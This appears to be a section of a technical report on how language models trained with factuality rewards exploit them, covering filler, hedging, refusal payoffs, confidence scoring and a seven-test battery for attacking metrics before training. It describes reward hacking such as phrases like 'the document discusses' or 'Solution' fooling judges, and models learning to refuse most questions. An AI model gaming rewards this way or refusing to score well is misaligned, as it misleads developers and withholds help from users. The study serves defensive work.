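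Judge models differ in whether they prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Llama was among the models that favored the longer answer, Claude tended to favor the shorter one, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. These results slightly ease concerns about length bias in the win rates from Chen and colleagues' ablation, which came from GPT-4o, but are less reassuring about the training reward, which came from a Llama model. An instruction to ignore length, like the one in their prompt, may not be enough to remove this bias.

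Reward models also have length biases, which can favor longer or shorter answers. Every reward model tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) had a length bias, and several of the newer ones penalized verbosity so heavily that a concise wrong answer could beat a longer correct one. A developer therefore needs to test the particular judge they use, for instance with pairs of answers that are identical except that one has an extra paragraph of true but irrelevant material.

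Correcting the bias with another term can cause new problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty to GRPO training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Similarly, in the factuality ablation, a term meant to prevent short answers made the answers less relevant. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking several traits at once and measuring them on the trained model's own outputs, because a fixed set of test answers can't show what the policy has learned to do.

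### Detecting filler

The most direct check is to have a language model label each supported claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt, and to track the irrelevant share. Amatya and colleagues compared such labels with those of two annotators and found that they matched for 86% of the claims on which the annotators agreed. The model was right about 99% of the claims it labeled relevant, but 45% of those it labeled irrelevant were actually relevant. SAFE's relevance check had a similar fault.

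These errors make the absolute share of filler unreliable, and models write some filler even before this training, so it is more informative to compare the starting model with the trained one. If the same labeler marks 10% of the starting model's supported claims as irrelevant and 30% of the trained model's, training has probably added filler, even if both figures are too high.

The score also depends on how the metric treats claims that the labeler rejects as irrelevant. Suppose the answer about Wildes has 21 supported claims, of which only his profession is relevant. If the metric drops the other 20, precision is 1/1, the same as for an answer that gives only his profession. If it keeps them in the total but no longer counts them as supported, precision is 1/21, or about 0.05. As a training reward, the second rule discourages filler, but it also penalizes relevant claims that the labeler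 rejects by mistake. If the labeler often rejected a relevant claim, the model would learn to leave it out.

Comparing the factuality score with the win rate takes less work, because it needs no claim labels beyond those the reward already uses. When precision and the number of supported claims both rise while the win rate falls, filler is a likely cause. If the number of supported claims falls instead, the model is more likely to be leaving things out. The judge that decides the win rate should come from a different model family than the one in the reward, so that the two are less likely to share a bias.

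However, a good win rate doesn't show that a model's answers are accurate. In Chen and colleagues' tests of existing models, GPT-4o chose the answers of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, over those of the comparable Qwen 2.5 32B in 68% of comparisons, although QwQ-32B's factual precision was 13 points lower.

Averages can also hide filler on the questions where the model knows least. On Factory-Hard, the starting model made 7.8 supported claims per answer. After training with the precision term and the judge, it made 20.2, but its win rate was 47.1%, its lowest on the six benchmarks. The training may have brought out knowledge the starting model had not used, as Chen and colleagues suggest for the Bellevue answer. It could also have taught the model to do what the early version did with Leon Wildes. Labeling a sample of these answers for relevance would help to tell which.

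## Hedging, vagueness and refusing to answer

A model that lacks information on how long the ferry repairs will take can write about shipyards instead. It can also stay on the subject and claim less, by hedging ("may take"), generalizing ("some time"), writing something nobody can check, or declining to answer. These last four responses all look cautious to a reader, but factuality checkers treat them quite differently.

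### One sentence rewritten four ways

One of the four claims in the ferry summary, "repairs will take six months", was wrong because the article gives the time as six weeks. Suppose the model rewrites only that sentence. The results in the table follow from the scoring rules and are not measurements.

| Version | Does the article entail it? | Precision, all claims extracted | Precision, only verifiable claims extracted |
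|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs will take six months | no | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Repairs may take six months | unclear | 0.75 or 1.00 | 1.00 if the extractor drops it |
| Repairs will take some time | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Islanders deserve a better ferry | no | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| I don't know how long repairs will take | no | 0.75 or 1.00 | 1.00 |

A hedged statement is weaker than the plain one, so a good NLI model should accept it at least as readily. The effect on a claim-level score depends on the extractor. If the extractor strips the hedge and passes on "repairs will take six months", an honestly cautious model is penalized as much as a careless one. An extractor that keeps only verifiable claims, like the one Song and colleagues built for VeriScore, can drop the hedged sentence. A response with seven supported claims out of ten has a precision of 0.70. If the model hedges the other three and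 the extractor drops them, precision rises to 1.00, although the reader still sees all three doubtful statements.

Replacing a wrong claim with a vague one can score higher than deleting it, because the vague claim may count as supported. Under the smoothed precision S/(T + 1), the original summary scores 3/5. Deleting the wrong claim raises the score to 3/4, while replacing it with a vague one raises it to 4/5. In a biography, for example, "various awards" could replace the name of a particular prize.

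Uncheckable statements gain the most reward when the checker exempts them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models with a language model as the checker. Its instructions exempt opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers from verification. A long answer earns 1 if every other statement is supported and 0 if any is not, minus up to 0.2 for thin content and up to 0.2 for formatting errors. A well-formatted answer made only of opinions and disclaimers could therefore earn 0.8. A detailed answer earns about 1 if it has no errors and 0 otherwise, so it has the higher expected reward only when its chance of being error-free is above 80%.

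A complete refusal contains no claims, so S/T is 0/0 and the developer has to choose a convention. FActScore leaves refusals out of its average, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) count an answer without claims as correct in their evaluation, and Amatya and colleagues give such an answer a precision of zero. This choice can change the score more than the training does. FAITH, one of the methods Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, had learned to answer in a few words that often contained no claim. On a set of fact-seeking instructions, its precision was 0.10 when answers without claims counted as zero and 0.78 when they were left out.

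The same problem makes Wang, Yang and colleagues' (2025) own results hard to interpret. On FActScore questions, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers without a factual error rose from 5% to 44%. Human evaluators found that the trained model declined about 30% of these questions, so refusals could account for most of the gain. But refusals can't all have counted as error-free, because a second model, MiMo-7B, declined about 20% and one of its two trained versions scored only 10%.

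### Do trained models learn to hedge?

Direct evidence that factuality rewards make models vaguer is limited. Roit and colleagues' summarizer sometimes learned to replace a specific description with a broader one, and in Pham and colleagues' plain GRPO run, Llama-3.1-8B learned to write sentences with almost no content. Chen, Asai and colleagues print two trained models' answers to the same prompt, and the answer from the model trained on VeriScore is more superficial and more general. This is a single example, and irrelevant facts could explain that model's drop in AlpacaEval scores equally well.

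The evidence is weaker for hedging words such as "may". Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained models with a reward that penalizes only contradictions, and report that these models acknowledge uncertainty about particular facts in long answers. But their figures on abstention cover only short answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe an "evasive strategy" of overly brief or uninformative answers, which may or may not include hedging.

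Other results suggest that factuality rewards can also lead models to leave facts out. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B only for answers with no unsupported sentences. The share of such answers rose from 21% to 41%, while the average number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7 and coverage of required points also fell. By contrast, *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports 10% fewer hallucinations and almost no change in the number of named entities and similar items per answer, which went from 63.6 to 63.4. But counting entities can't detect hedging, because "Smith may have founded the firm" and "Smith founded the firm" contain the same ones.

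Models may thus exploit the reward by hedging more, but these results don't establish that they do. A developer can test for this by collecting hedged and plain claims from the starting and trained models, removing the hedges, and checking the claims. If the hedges reflect real doubt, the hedged claims should be wrong more often than the plain ones. If the trained model hedges more and its hedged claims are wrong no more often than its plain ones, its hedges don't indicate which claims are more likely to be wrong.

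### The price of a refusal

Refusal is easier to analyze because the reward often names a price for it. Suppose a correct answer earns a, a wrong one b and a refusal d. A model with probability p of being right expects pa + (1 − p)b from answering, which exceeds d when

p > (d − b)/(a − b).

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for an explicit refusal. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. This exceeds the reward for refusing only if p is above 2/3, as Amatya and colleagues also derive. A model that is 60% sure does better by refusing, even though its answer would probably be right.

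Other developers have chosen very different rewards for refusing to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats a refusal as neutral. For short answers, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give it a small bonus, while Chen, Asai and colleagues reward it as much as a correct answer.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Refusal | Answering pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
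| Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| KnowRL with refusals penalized | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1 | never |

Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the threshold. If we rescale the rewards so that a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, the threshold equals the reward for a refusal, which is 2/3 for KnowRL.

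In the last row, a refusal is at least as good as any answer, and only the KL penalty keeps the model from refusing every question. In theory, the best policy under that penalty raises the probability of correct answers and refusals by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 39% of the time and refuses 1% of the time. With the wrong answers gone, it would refuse less than 2% of the time. On a question that it initially answered correctly 2% of the time and refused 3% of the time, it would refuse 60% of the time.

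The results fit this account fairly well. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55% of the short factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. It hadn't lost knowledge, because when Chen, Asai and colleagues told it to guess instead of declining, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% before training. On biographies, it made 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The protection depends on the strength of the KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, the model in their ablation produced very short, uninformative answers, and raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this.

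### What KnowRL learned

KnowRL aims to improve a model's reasoning as well as its answers. GPT-4o-mini splits the written reasoning into atomic facts and checks each against a knowledge base. The reward is the sum of the share of supported facts, the score for the answer, and a format score of 1 if the format is correct or -1 if it is not. The model goes through ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning.

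The fact term can shift the two-thirds threshold. If the reasoning behind a refusal has a supported share 0.3 higher than that behind an answer, the threshold rises to 2.3/3, or 0.77. Amatya and colleagues instead describe the term as applying only to wrong answers. In that case, a wrong answer with half its facts supported would earn −0.5 instead of −1, and the threshold would fall to 0.60.

Ren and colleagues tested several versions of the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. In the table, the share of correct answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

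| Reward | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.0 | 20.3 | 1.7 |
| Format only | 74.0 | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Format and facts | 80.7 | 17.3 | 2.0 |
| Format and answer payoff | 60.7 | 37.3 | 2.0 |
| Full reward | 57.7 | 40.7 | 1.7 |
| Full reward, refusals at −1 | 78.7 | 20.3 | 1.0 |

The full reward reduced wrong answers by 20 points, but the model got five questions right both before and after training. Checking the facts in the reasoning did not reduce wrong answers by itself, and the answer reward produced most of the improvement. On the Chinese version of SimpleQA, the answer reward without the fact-checking term produced fewer wrong answers (41%) than the full reward (58%).

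These refusals were mostly justified. With a 2% chance of being right, answering earns an average of −0.94, so the reward favors declining almost every question in this set. Yet the trained model still attempted 59% of them. The drawback, losing correct answers, appears when a model knows more. Ren and colleagues also sampled five answers per question from each model. For Skywork-OR1-7B, another small reasoning model, wrong answers fell from 59% to 40%, but correct ones also fell, from 4.8% to 3.2%.

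A metric that excludes refusals can make such a loss look like progress. Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions. It declined 93% of them and answered two correctly, while the starting model declined 10% and answered nine correctly. Yet accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% (9/449) to 5.7% (2/35). KnowRL's own reward values make the change look even better, with the average rising from −0.74 to 0.87. A model that refused every question would score 1.00, and several of Amatya and colleagues' own training runs ended close to that point.

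### Moving the threshold

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents. They varied the reward for a refusal and kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1. When the reward for a refusal is set to −1, a refusal earns the same as a wrong answer.

| Price of a refusal | Threshold | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
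|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The models responded much as the thresholds predict. Between the last two rows, refusals rose by 9.7 points, while correct answers fell by 6.1 and wrong ones by 3.6. The additional refusals therefore replaced answers that were right about 63% of the time, a rate between the two thresholds. The step from −0.5 to 0 was a better trade-off, with wrong answers falling by 7.5 points and correct ones by 1.1. These are differences between separate runs, so the exact figures may partly reflect chance.

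Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for refusing works best. Their main score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, also treats refusals as neutral, which favors that result. If a refusal is worth half a correct answer to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for refusing scores 51.6, against 49.2 for the model trained with the neutral reward. The best reward therefore depends on how much harm an error does in the intended application. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found the same trade-off in experiments that included mathematics, where moderate rewards for refusing reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

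TruthRL did not teach the model to refuse indiscriminately. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside its training data, the model declined 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than it solved before TruthRL training. R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to reproduce "I don't know" for questions it can't answer, led the same model to decline 91% of the problems.

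GRPO makes this selectivity possible because it compares answers to the same question. Under TruthRL's rewards, a refusal scores above the group average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones. The model therefore learns to refuse only the questions it usually gets wrong.

### The case for rewarding abstention

A reward that gives no credit for abstaining encourages guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a major reason why language models confidently state falsehoods even after extensive training. When a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way.

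Ordinary accuracy and factual precision thus reward opposite behavior. When asked for a birthday, a model that maximizes accuracy will name a specific date, whereas a model that maximizes precision will tend to give a vague answer such as "sometime in autumn". Two training runs support Kalai and colleagues' argument. In TruthRL's −1 run, refusals almost vanished. In the KnowRL run that penalized refusals, they increased at first because the penalty for errors made the model cautious, but later the model learned to guess and wrong answers rose again.

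Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so t is the confidence at which answering and refusing score the same on average. The penalty is 9 at t = 0.9 and 3 at t = 0.75, although the paper gives 2 for the latter. When the prompt states the target, a single model can do well at every value by answering only when its confidence is above t. Without a stated target, no fixed behavior suits all penalties, because refusing more often works better when they are heavy and answering more often works better when they are light.

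Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which told it to write "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed this instruction at test time, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions. A developer who tests refusals only with the instruction may overestimate how often the model will refuse without it.

### Scoring stated confidence

A refusal withholds information that would help a reader who can tolerate some doubt. Hedging can be more useful if the strength of the hedge matches the chance of error. To reward this matching, a developer can have the model state a probability q for each claim and score that probability once the checker has decided whether the claim is true.

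The Brier score is the squared difference (q − z)², where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and lower is better. If a claim has probability p of being true, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the model does best by stating its real probability. Suppose it makes 20 claims. Nine of the ten it is confident about are true, and three of the ten it is unsure about are true.

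| Behavior | Confidence, well-known claims | Confidence, doubtful claims | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Blanket hedging | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Honest hedging | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Blanket hedging is perfectly calibrated in this example, since 12 of the 20 claims are true and the model always states 60%. A check of calibration alone would miss it. The Brier score penalizes it because giving every claim the same confidence doesn't show the reader which claims are doubtful.

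*LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to attach a confidence score to each sentence of a long answer. The model should give false statements low scores, but it isn't penalized merely for including them. It can therefore include a doubtful detail without presenting it as certain.

Scoring confidence doesn't ensure that the text is informative. "The ferry carries passengers", stated with full confidence, gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a calibrated 30% confidence in a useful but doubtful detail has an expected score of 0.21. A model that chooses its own claims can therefore gain by choosing safe ones. One of *LoVeC*'s two evaluation settings avoids this by fixing the text and having the model give only the confidence scores, and a training reward could do the same.

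Another option is to train for the two goals one after the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes ReDoubt, a method that first trains a model for accuracy and then for confidence. It uses a logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −log q for a true claim and −log(1 − q) for a false one, where q is the stated confidence. The penalty for a false claim stated with complete certainty would be infinite, so ReDoubt caps the score.

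Ordinary prose rarely contains probabilities, and Kalai and colleagues warn that stating them everywhere would sound unnatural. A developer can use coarser labels such as low, medium and high, but has to assign each label a probability before scoring it, as with words like "may" and "probably". If "may" counts as 50%, a model that uses it for every claim gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether the claims are true or false, which is worse than honest hedging in the example above.

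## Testing a metric by attack before training on it

A developer can look for most of these exploits before training by writing responses that deserve a low reward and checking which ones score well. Writing and scoring a few hundred such responses costs far less than a failed training run. Early tests of this kind checked whether a metric labels text correctly, which isn't quite enough for a reward, because a metric can label a useless text correctly and still reward it.

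### Early tests with inserted errors

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) set five conditions for a factuality metric. A summary should score between a random summary from the same dataset and the human-written reference. The score should fall as errors accumulate, for every common type of error and in every domain, and it should agree with human judgment. To test sensitivity to errors, they inserted one, two or three mistakes into reference summaries and recorded the average score.

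Some metrics gave better scores to summaries with inserted errors. ROUGE-1, which here measured the words that a summary shares with its article, rose from 10.61 for the intact XSum references to 10.92 after three errors that didn't involve names. FEQA, a question-answering metric, correctly fell from 27.9 to 15.8 after three errors in names. But on 250 model-written summaries, FEQA's scores had almost no correlation with the number of errors that annotators found. Inserted errors can therefore rule a metric out, but passing such a test doesn't show that the metric works on real output.

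The five conditions also don't cover text that is true but nearly empty, and this gap matters for training. Gabriel and colleagues do expect an empty string to score near 0, but they expect a "summary" identical to the source to score near 1.

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, examined 140 cases that the checker FactCC had misjudged and turned four kinds of mistake into automatic edits: replacing a verb or adjective with its opposite, changing a number or date, altering a name, and deleting a clause or phrase. They applied each kind of edit to six sets of sentences, producing 24 test sets for six checkers.

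Replacing a word with its opposite reduced accuracy most for a classifier trained on Multi-NLI. It correctly classified 92.9% of sentences taken from the source document, but only 12.4% after the replacement. All the edited sentences were unsupported, so the classifier accepted almost nine in ten of them, as its bias towards shared words would predict.

FactCC appeared to improve from 40.6% to 63.2% under the same attack when the sentences came from reference summaries. It was already rejecting most reworded sentences, and the edit made rejection the right answer. A test should therefore pair each harmful edit with a harmless one, or a checker that rejects everything will pass.

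Deletion was one of the harmless edits. Almost a third of the FactCC mistakes that Chen, Liu and Qiu examined involved a faithful summary with a detail missing. A good checker should accept such a summary, even though this lets a model in training omit details without penalty.

Adding 34,912 edited examples to FactCC's training data raised its accuracy on the opposite-word sentences from 27.4% to 86.0%, with hardly any loss on the unedited ones. But the test used the same four types of edit as the new training data, so the result is weak evidence of how FactCC would handle other kinds of attack.

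### Meaningless phrases and irrelevant truths

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024, revised 2025), Ramprasad and Wallace added text without content to test how it changed the scores of six metrics. QuestEval generates and answers questions, and SummaC-Conv applies an NLI model to pairs of sentences. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to score text. The sixth metric is GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate how consistent a summary is with its source.

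They first measured how well surface features alone could predict human verdicts. A small neural network was trained on features such as shared word pairs, shared names and the length of the summary relative to the source. A case was easy if the network was confidently right, and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics did worse on the hard cases, and the drop was sharp for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. Part of the drop may be unavoidable, since cases that the annotators mislabeled are likely to be among the hard ones. But training could well make hard cases more common, because a policy that learns to reuse the source's words and names gives its remaining errors the surface features of a faithful summary.

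The next test compared real corrections with irrelevant changes. Annotators had already written minimally corrected versions of a set of flawed summaries. A useful metric's score should rise after a correction and stay the same after edits that don't affect the facts. QuestEval's scores barely changed after corrections. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to the uncorrected summary often raised SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scores at least as much as correcting the summary did.

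Ramprasad and Wallace found the fixed phrases by taking the top fifth of summaries by each metric's score and looking for word pairs that were unusually common there. These pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", so they tried the fragment "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. Replacing the summary with these phrases raised scores by more than 0.2 on the same four metrics. Appending them to the summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as real corrections did. The gains were often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller models.

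Some published examples help explain why. The last column, added for this report, is the average of the summary's score and the phrase's score.

| Metric | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Both together | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

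For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is the average of the two sentences' scores. Both metrics wrongly accept the phrase, and averaging then dilutes the bad sentence, just as a trivial claim dilutes errors in factual precision. For the other two metrics, the phrase raises the score by more than averaging can explain. The examples are hand-picked, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

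The GPT-4o-mini prompt was the hardest to game. It scored corrected summaries higher, and the added phrases hardly changed its scores. Its weakness was that it relied on prior knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles and altered versions of them. An altered article might place Mount Everest in Peru, which makes "Everest is in Peru" the faithful summary and "Everest is in Nepal" the unfaithful one. The model scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with genuine articles and 3.1% with altered ones.

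An error rate of 3.1% is still low, and few real sources are altered. But news reports and fiction often contradict what a model learned in training. For such sources, the reward would sometimes favor a policy that ignores the document and writes what the checker learned in training. Roit and colleagues suspected the same fault in their NLI model.

### Long documents

Many checkers can't read a long document at once, so the developer has to add a retrieval step, which also affects the score. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) scored summaries of science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and computer science papers. For each summary sentence, their program retrieves the most similar source sentences along with their neighbors, scores the summary sentence against each snippet, and keeps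 the highest score. The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

Taking the highest score means one snippet has to support the whole sentence. If a sentence combines facts from distant pages, there may be no snippet that fully supports it. As a training reward, this procedure would favor sentences that each restate a single passage of the document.

On the legal judgments, AlignScore's average for the same summaries rose from 0.36 with only the retrieved sentences to 0.64 with two neighboring sentences added on each side. SummaC-Conv's average rose only from 0.33 to 0.34. Because the amount of context can change scores this much, a developer should attack the complete reward with the retrieval settings planned for training, and repeat the tests if those settings change.

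Mujahid and colleagues also made seven kinds of edits that should leave the score unchanged. UniEval mishandled harmless negation on all three datasets, and MiniCheck had trouble with it mainly on the legal texts. Both had shown the same weakness in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, which included edits such as changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize".

Their results don't consistently show that vague text scores higher, even though weaker statements should be less likely to be wrong. In the legal judgments and, less clearly, the stories, summary sentences that resembled many parts of the source scored lower than those tied to one passage. In the computer science papers, they scored higher. Without human labels, it's unclear how many of the low-scoring sentences were wrong. Still, training with the same checker may reward vagueness in one domain and penalize it in another.

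### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use a prompted language model as the checker, which has different weaknesses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) found one when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was supposed to compare each response with the correct answer, but it kept rewarding these openers.

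Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of reasoning problems. The table gives the share of these responses that each judge accepted, on average and for the worst combination of response and problem set. It also gives each judge's agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

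| Judge | Agreement with people | Accepted, average (%) | Accepted, worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a grader | 0.91 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, with added negative examples | 0.90 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Qwen2.5-72B matched human judgments on ordinary answers nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty responses more than four times as often. A developer who chose a judge by its benchmark accuracy could easily have picked Qwen2.5-72B without noticing this weakness.

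The last row shows Zhao and colleagues' fix. They took the opening sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labeled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers. Most of the gain over the plain 7-billion-parameter model came from the ordinary grading data, and the added examples mainly reduced the worst cases. Asking the judge to reason first and vote over five attempts was unreliable, lowering the 72-billion-parameter model's average to 50.9% but raising the smaller model's to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school mathematics from 87.6% to zero, but its rate on open-ended questions fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

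*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found that judges without task-specific training are easy to exploit through reinforcement learning on school mathematics. In a decompose-then-verify reward, an extractor should find no claims in a response like "Solution", so the reward depends on how the developer scores responses without claims. The risk is greater when a judge rates the whole response.

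Judges also tend to rely on their own knowledge when it conflicts with the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a response, and asked only whether the response matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected responses that matched the new reference. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points without its reasoning mode and 14 with it.

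Stronger wording in the prompt helped somewhat. On one set of general questions, it reduced GPT-4o's loss from 37.3 points to 22.5. Step-by-step reasoning made the loss slightly larger for random replacements and smaller for plausible ones.

Newer models may be safer, given GPT-5's small loss, but *Task Matters* (2025) warns against relying on this. It found the same tendency in GPT-4o and suggests that it may be stronger in GPT-5.2, based on how that model handles text that contradicts its knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested only answer grading, and Ramprasad and Wallace saw the effect much less often in summarization. Anyone using a judge to measure faithfulness can test it the same way by changing a few well-known facts in the source documents.

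### Seven tests to run before training

The tests below are ordered from least to most resource-intensive. They need perhaps 200 prompts from the training set, one response to each from the starting model, and corrected versions of the responses that contain errors. The thresholds are rules of thumb.

| Test | What to score | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty phrase | "The document discusses", "Solution" or a blank, alone and appended | Alone, it matches a typical real response; appended, it raises the score |
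| 2. Appended true sentence | A flawed response plus an irrelevant sentence from the source or evidence | It gains at least half as much as a correction |
| 3. Repetition | A flawed response with one supported claim reworded 1, 5 and 20 times | The score climbs with the number of repeats |
| 4. Trivial claims | The same with obvious claims, and a response made only of them | The score climbs, or the trivial response beats an honest one |
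| 5. Generalization | A correct, specific response and a vaguer version of it | The vague version scores as high |
| 6. Negation | A harmless negation, and one that reverses the meaning | The harmless edit costs about as much as the harmful one |
| 7. Best-of-n | The top-scoring response out of 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples | Quality falls as n grows, by a measure outside the reward |

A raw gain of 0.1 means little by itself, so we compare the gain from an attack with the gain from correcting an error. In the ferry summary, three of four claims are supported, so correcting the repair time raises factual precision by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1.00. Repeating a supported claim once raises it by 0.05, five times by 0.14 and twenty times by 0.21. A developer who tried only one repeat would see a fifth of the gain from a correction and might dismiss the problem, but twenty repeats produce more than four fifths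 of that gain.

Averages can also hide the comparisons that matter in GRPO, which ranks responses to the same prompt. Counting how often the flawed response, with the attack applied, outscores the corrected one in each test would reveal them. The scores should come from the full reward, including any terms for length, detail or preference, since those terms may stop an attack or increase its reward.

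In the second test, the added sentence must be irrelevant to the request. A sentence about the free bus would deserve credit in the ferry summary, because readers need to know about it. The fourth test can use Jiang and colleagues' bleached claims. The comparison with an honest response matters most here, because their models scored well with trivial text alone.

The right repair depends on which test the metric fails. Accepting an empty phrase or rejecting a harmless negation is an error that better training data for the checker may fix. If the metric fails the second to fifth tests, the scoring rule may be at fault instead.

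With best-of-n selection, a developer can test a metric without first guessing what the exploit might be. The developer samples n responses, lets the metric choose the best, and has people or an independent judge rate the winners. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, did something similar with COMET, a metric that compares translations with references. They sampled translations and picked the one COMET rated highest when the other samples served as references. The chosen translations showed that COMET wasn't sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. Training COMET on additional synthetic examples did not fully remove the problem.

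The winner's own score is a poor guide to its quality because choosing the highest score favors samples that the metric overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this "winner's curse" becomes more likely as the number of samples grows. A widening gap between the metric and the independent rating is therefore normal even for a fairly good metric. If the independent rating drops as the number of samples rises from 16 to 64, selecting by the metric is already favoring worse responses, and training on it would probably do the same.

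### Will a policy ever write such text?

No summarizer naturally ends a summary with "the document discusses", so one could object that a metric need not handle such input. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present these metrics as suitable for any document and summary. The objection still has some force for ordinary evaluation, because a metric can rank normal summaries well even if odd phrases distort its scores.

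That argument has much less force in training, because the policy chooses the text that the metric scores. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models directly on several quality metrics, including BLEURT, which scores a translation by comparing its meaning with a reference. When they trained an English-to-German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT scores rose by 15% while its score on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, fell to zero. The model had learned to write a garbled hotel review whatever the source text was. Two near-identical versions of the review made up over a third of the model's 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when the reference was a wish for sunshine.

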